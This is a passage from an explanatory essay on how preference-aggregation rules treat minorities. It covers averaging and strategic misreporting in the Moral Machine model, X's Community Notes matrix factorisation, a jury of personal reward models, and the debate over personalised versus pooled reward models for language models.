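The minority loses most when its values differ most from the majority's, and it wins no disputes if the two vectors point in opposite directions. A majority vote on each dilemma would be harsher, because in this model the minority would lose every dispute, however similar the two groups' values are.

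Averaging also rewards dishonesty. In the 80–20 case, the majority could report the vector (0.97, −0.25) instead of (1, 0), claiming to dislike what the minority wants. The average then points exactly along the majority's true vector, and the minority loses every dispute. The minority cannot do better by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups settle into stable strategies like these. If the groups are nearly opposite, or close to equal in size, there may be no stable outcome. Visitors to Moral Machine would find this harder to do because they answer dilemmas instead of reporting vectors, but people who knew the average and the size of each group could do it without coordinating.

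Feffer and colleagues consider two other rules. Taking the median of each feature removes the incentive for an individual to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following that person's preferences gives a 20% minority its way in 20% of disputes, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have long objected that this leaves too much to chance, and a random choice would be hard to justify to the family of a pedestrian harmed by it.

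### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, uses matrix factorisation to decide which corrections to show under posts. Volunteers write short notes and rate one another's as helpful or not. X says it shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

The company's own researchers described the method when it was called Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict user u's rating of note n as

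r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The formula is the one used for film ratings, with the user's and the note's biases here called intercepts and written as i_u and i_n. The last term is the match between the user's viewpoint and the note's. A viewpoint is a position on a single hidden dimension, as the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains.

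A film service needs the last term to personalize its predictions. X estimates that term to remove it, and ranks notes by each note's intercept, which is the same for all users.

Suppose μ is 0.5, no rater is especially lenient, and raters are at +1 or −1 on the main political divide. Everyone at +1 finds the first note helpful and everyone at −1 finds it unhelpful, so the model gives it an intercept of 0 and a note factor of 0.5. On each side, 90% of raters find the second note helpful, so its intercept is 0.4 and its factor is 0. If 90 of every 100 raters are at +1, both notes have 90% approval. An earlier version of Birdwatch displayed notes with at least 84% approval and would have shown both. A rule requiring an intercept of at least 0.4 would show only the second.

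According to X's March 2025 documentation, every note waits at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings. If a second model predicts that a note will soon lose its helpful status, it can wait up to 180 minutes, but matrix factorisation always determines the final status. X also marks a note as unhelpful if both sides reject it. This requires ratings from at least three raters with positive positions and three with negative ones, an average helpfulness of at most 0.4 on each side, and a mean of the two averages of at most 0.3.

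### Groups that do not lie along the main divide

The formula protects a group only if the hidden dimension separates that group from the others. Suppose 45 raters are at +1 on that dimension, 45 are at −1, and ten members of a religious minority are at 0 because they are split on ordinary politics. A note misrepresents their religion. The other 90 raters find it helpful and the ten do not. The hidden dimension cannot explain this disagreement, so the intercept is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and X shows the note.

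If the dimension separated the minority from everyone else, with the 90 at +1 and the ten at −1, the same ratings would give an intercept of 0 and X would not show the note. The ten people have the same opinion in both cases, but the first model has no factor for what sets them apart, just as a film model with too few factors can miss a small group's taste. The minority's opinion is therefore lost during inference, and no later step can recover it.

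Even a group that the dimension does separate can lose its protection if zero is in the wrong place. A note's intercept reflects the predicted rating by someone at position 0, so the method treats two sides of unequal size alike only if zero lies midway between them. If the model instead puts the average rater at 0, with the 90 at +0.2 and the ten at −1.8, the intercept rises from 0 to 0.4. Both placements fit the ratings equally well, so the penalties used in training determine which one the model learns.

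If only the ten find a note helpful, it does not appear. Its intercept is −0.4 when the ten are at 0, and 0 when they are at −1 and the others are at +1. At best, the method lets a small group block a note, but it never lets the group publish one without support from others, even when the group knows the subject best.

Adding a factor would help only if there were enough ratings to estimate it. In the 45 weeks Wojcik and colleagues studied, 7,544 raters gave about 161,000 ratings to 15,368 notes, covering 0.14% of the possible rater-note pairs. The average note had about ten ratings, so a group with a tenth of the raters would supply about one. X also documents separate models for notes on particular topics. Such a model could find a divide that matters on one topic but not in politics generally, though it has fewer ratings to learn from.

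### Whom Community Notes serves

Wojcik and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Twitter users and found that people of different political affiliations considered the notes the method selected more helpful than those a simpler rule selected. On Twitter, people who saw a note on a post were significantly less likely to share or like it. This is good evidence that the method works across the main political divide. Because the survey compared people by political affiliation, it could not measure how well the notes served groups that differ in other ways.

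The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, an advisory opinion about Meta's plan to use a similar system outside the United States, warns that a single measure of polarisation can be too simple where politics, ethnicity, religion, language and caste all divide people. X's algorithm might then publish misleading or harmful notes that majority groups agree on. The Board had no detailed data on Meta's system, so it based this warning on the design. It also received submissions suggesting that notes in languages other than English are much less likely to get ratings or appear on X. If so, some of the people the system serves worst are missing from the ratings.

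Requiring agreement has a drawback for everyone, since only about 10% of notes ever appear on posts, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). People can also abuse a veto. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes an account that made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. After a note refuting the claim became visible, the account asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later the note lost its helpful status, though it is unclear how many subscribers had rated it.

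Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the Community Notes model gives all raters equal influence after accounting for ideology. They propose a quality-sensitive version meant to need fewer ratings and resist manipulation. Deciding which raters should have less influence requires care, because a rater whose answers the one-factor model predicts badly may be careless, but may also belong to a group that the factor does not describe.

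### A jury of personal reward models

Moral Machine's proposal merges everyone's preferences before a decision arises, so nobody can later see who would have objected. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, keeps them separate. The method has three stages:

1. It learns a few shared reward components and a vector of weights for each person, as LoRe does, but allows negative weights.
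2. When a language model has to answer a question, it proposes several answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. As society's values change, new people answer a small set of questions. The system fits their weights to the old components and adds them to the pool of jurors.

The third stage is meant to keep an AI system from preserving the values that prevailed when developers trained it, without requiring them to retrain it.

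Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman set the components by hand, rather than learning them, to match six moral concerns from psychology: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each century had two types of people. For example, 75% of the 16th-century people were traditionalists, whose weight on equality averaged −1.0, and 70% of the 21st-century people were progressives, whose weight on purity averaged −0.6. LoRe's original weights could not have represented either type on these components.

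To test how accurately preferences were inferred, Freedman fitted each person's weights to their comparisons and checked how often the fitted and true rewards ranked two new answers the same way. The rankings matched for 91% of pairs for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. These figures are high partly because the components were exactly the ones that determined people's choices. They are also averages for each century, so they don't show whether the model was less accurate for the 25% of 16th-century people who were reformists or the 30% of 21st-century people who were conservatives.

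To study aggregation, Freedman gave juries of 30 a choice of ten answers to each of three questions and compared four voting rules:

- Plurality counts only first choices.
- Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes.
- A Borda count gives an answer points for every answer ranked below it.
- Copeland's method picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests.

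The table shows which numbered answer won most often over 200 random juries. The mixed jury had ten people from each century.

| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed: plurality or instant runoff | Mixed: Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 (1 under Borda) | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 (4 under Borda or Copeland) | 3 | 3 |

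When all the jurors came from the same century, the voting rule changed the winner in only two of nine cases. For mixed juries, it changed the winner on two of the three questions. Rules based on first choices picked the 16th century's favourite, while rules that use whole rankings picked the 20th century's. Both sets of rules used the same ballots, so the difference comes entirely from aggregation.

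The 21st-century jurors made up a third of the mixed jury, but their favourite was never the most common winner under any rule, probably because traditionalists from two centuries supported similar answers. On average, those traditionalists held 12.5 of the 30 seats, while 21st-century progressives held seven. The experiment used three questions and invented voters, so it cannot show which rule is fairest, but it shows that modelling a minority accurately does not guarantee it any influence.

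Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury's values can drift from the population's. If the pool keeps jurors from the last ω rounds of recruitment, and the population's values move by at most δ per round, then

distance ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

The distance is the average amount by which people's values would have to move to turn one group into the other, where only the direction of their weights counts. The last term is the penalty for keeping old jurors. With five rounds and a δ of 0.02, it is 0.04. Keeping jurors longer raises this term but enlarges the jury, which lowers the sampling error.

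Like average prediction error, this distance can be small even when the jury leaves out a minority. If 99% of people share one direction and 1% have the opposite one, a jury drawn only from the 99% is 0.02 from the population, because opposite directions are 2 apart. A random jury of 30 from this population has a 74% chance of including nobody from the 1%. The limit also assumes the components are fixed. If people come to care about something that no component represents, new jurors can't vote for it, and the system still preserves an old set of values.

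### Personal models, or one decision for everyone

Training a single reward model is also a way of deciding for a group. Freedman cites a proof that pooling everyone's comparisons implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, so a developer who does this has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without noticing.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that language models usually don't need to decide for a group. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on their pooled preferences will favour directness for everyone. The problem grows with the number of preferences. If people split 60–40 on each of three unrelated matters of style, only 22% are in the majority on all three (0.6³), so a model that always follows the majority disappoints the other 78% in at least one way. A model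 can give one person a long answer and another a short one, so suiting one person doesn't require disappointing another.

Gârbacea therefore says personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making the majority worse off. That is true if the system infers their preferences correctly, but in the tests on PRISM and Chatbot Arena, most personalised reward models predicted real people's choices worse than a shared one did. With only a handful of comparisons, a personal model may misjudge preferences that a shared model would have lost in aggregation, and the user has no easy way to tell which error caused a bad answer. Gârbacea also acknowledges risks such as filter bubbles and manipulation, and would keep the same safety limits for all users, which means someone still has to choose those limits for the whole group.

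Other decisions cannot be tailored to each user because they affect other people too. A car that followed its owner's preferences would impose them on pedestrians. If X showed each reader only the notes the formula predicts they will find helpful, the first note in the example above would appear to every reader at +1 and to no reader at −1. Each side would see corrections of the other side's posts but few corrections of its own posts, which would defeat the purpose of the notes.

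Personal models can still be useful in these cases because they show who loses under each rule. They are most trustworthy when a small group of affected people gives a lot of feedback. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to send each food donation to one of hundreds of organisations. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. When the models are that accurate, most of the remaining disagreement is about who should get the food, and the people involved can debate voting rules knowing what each rule would do.
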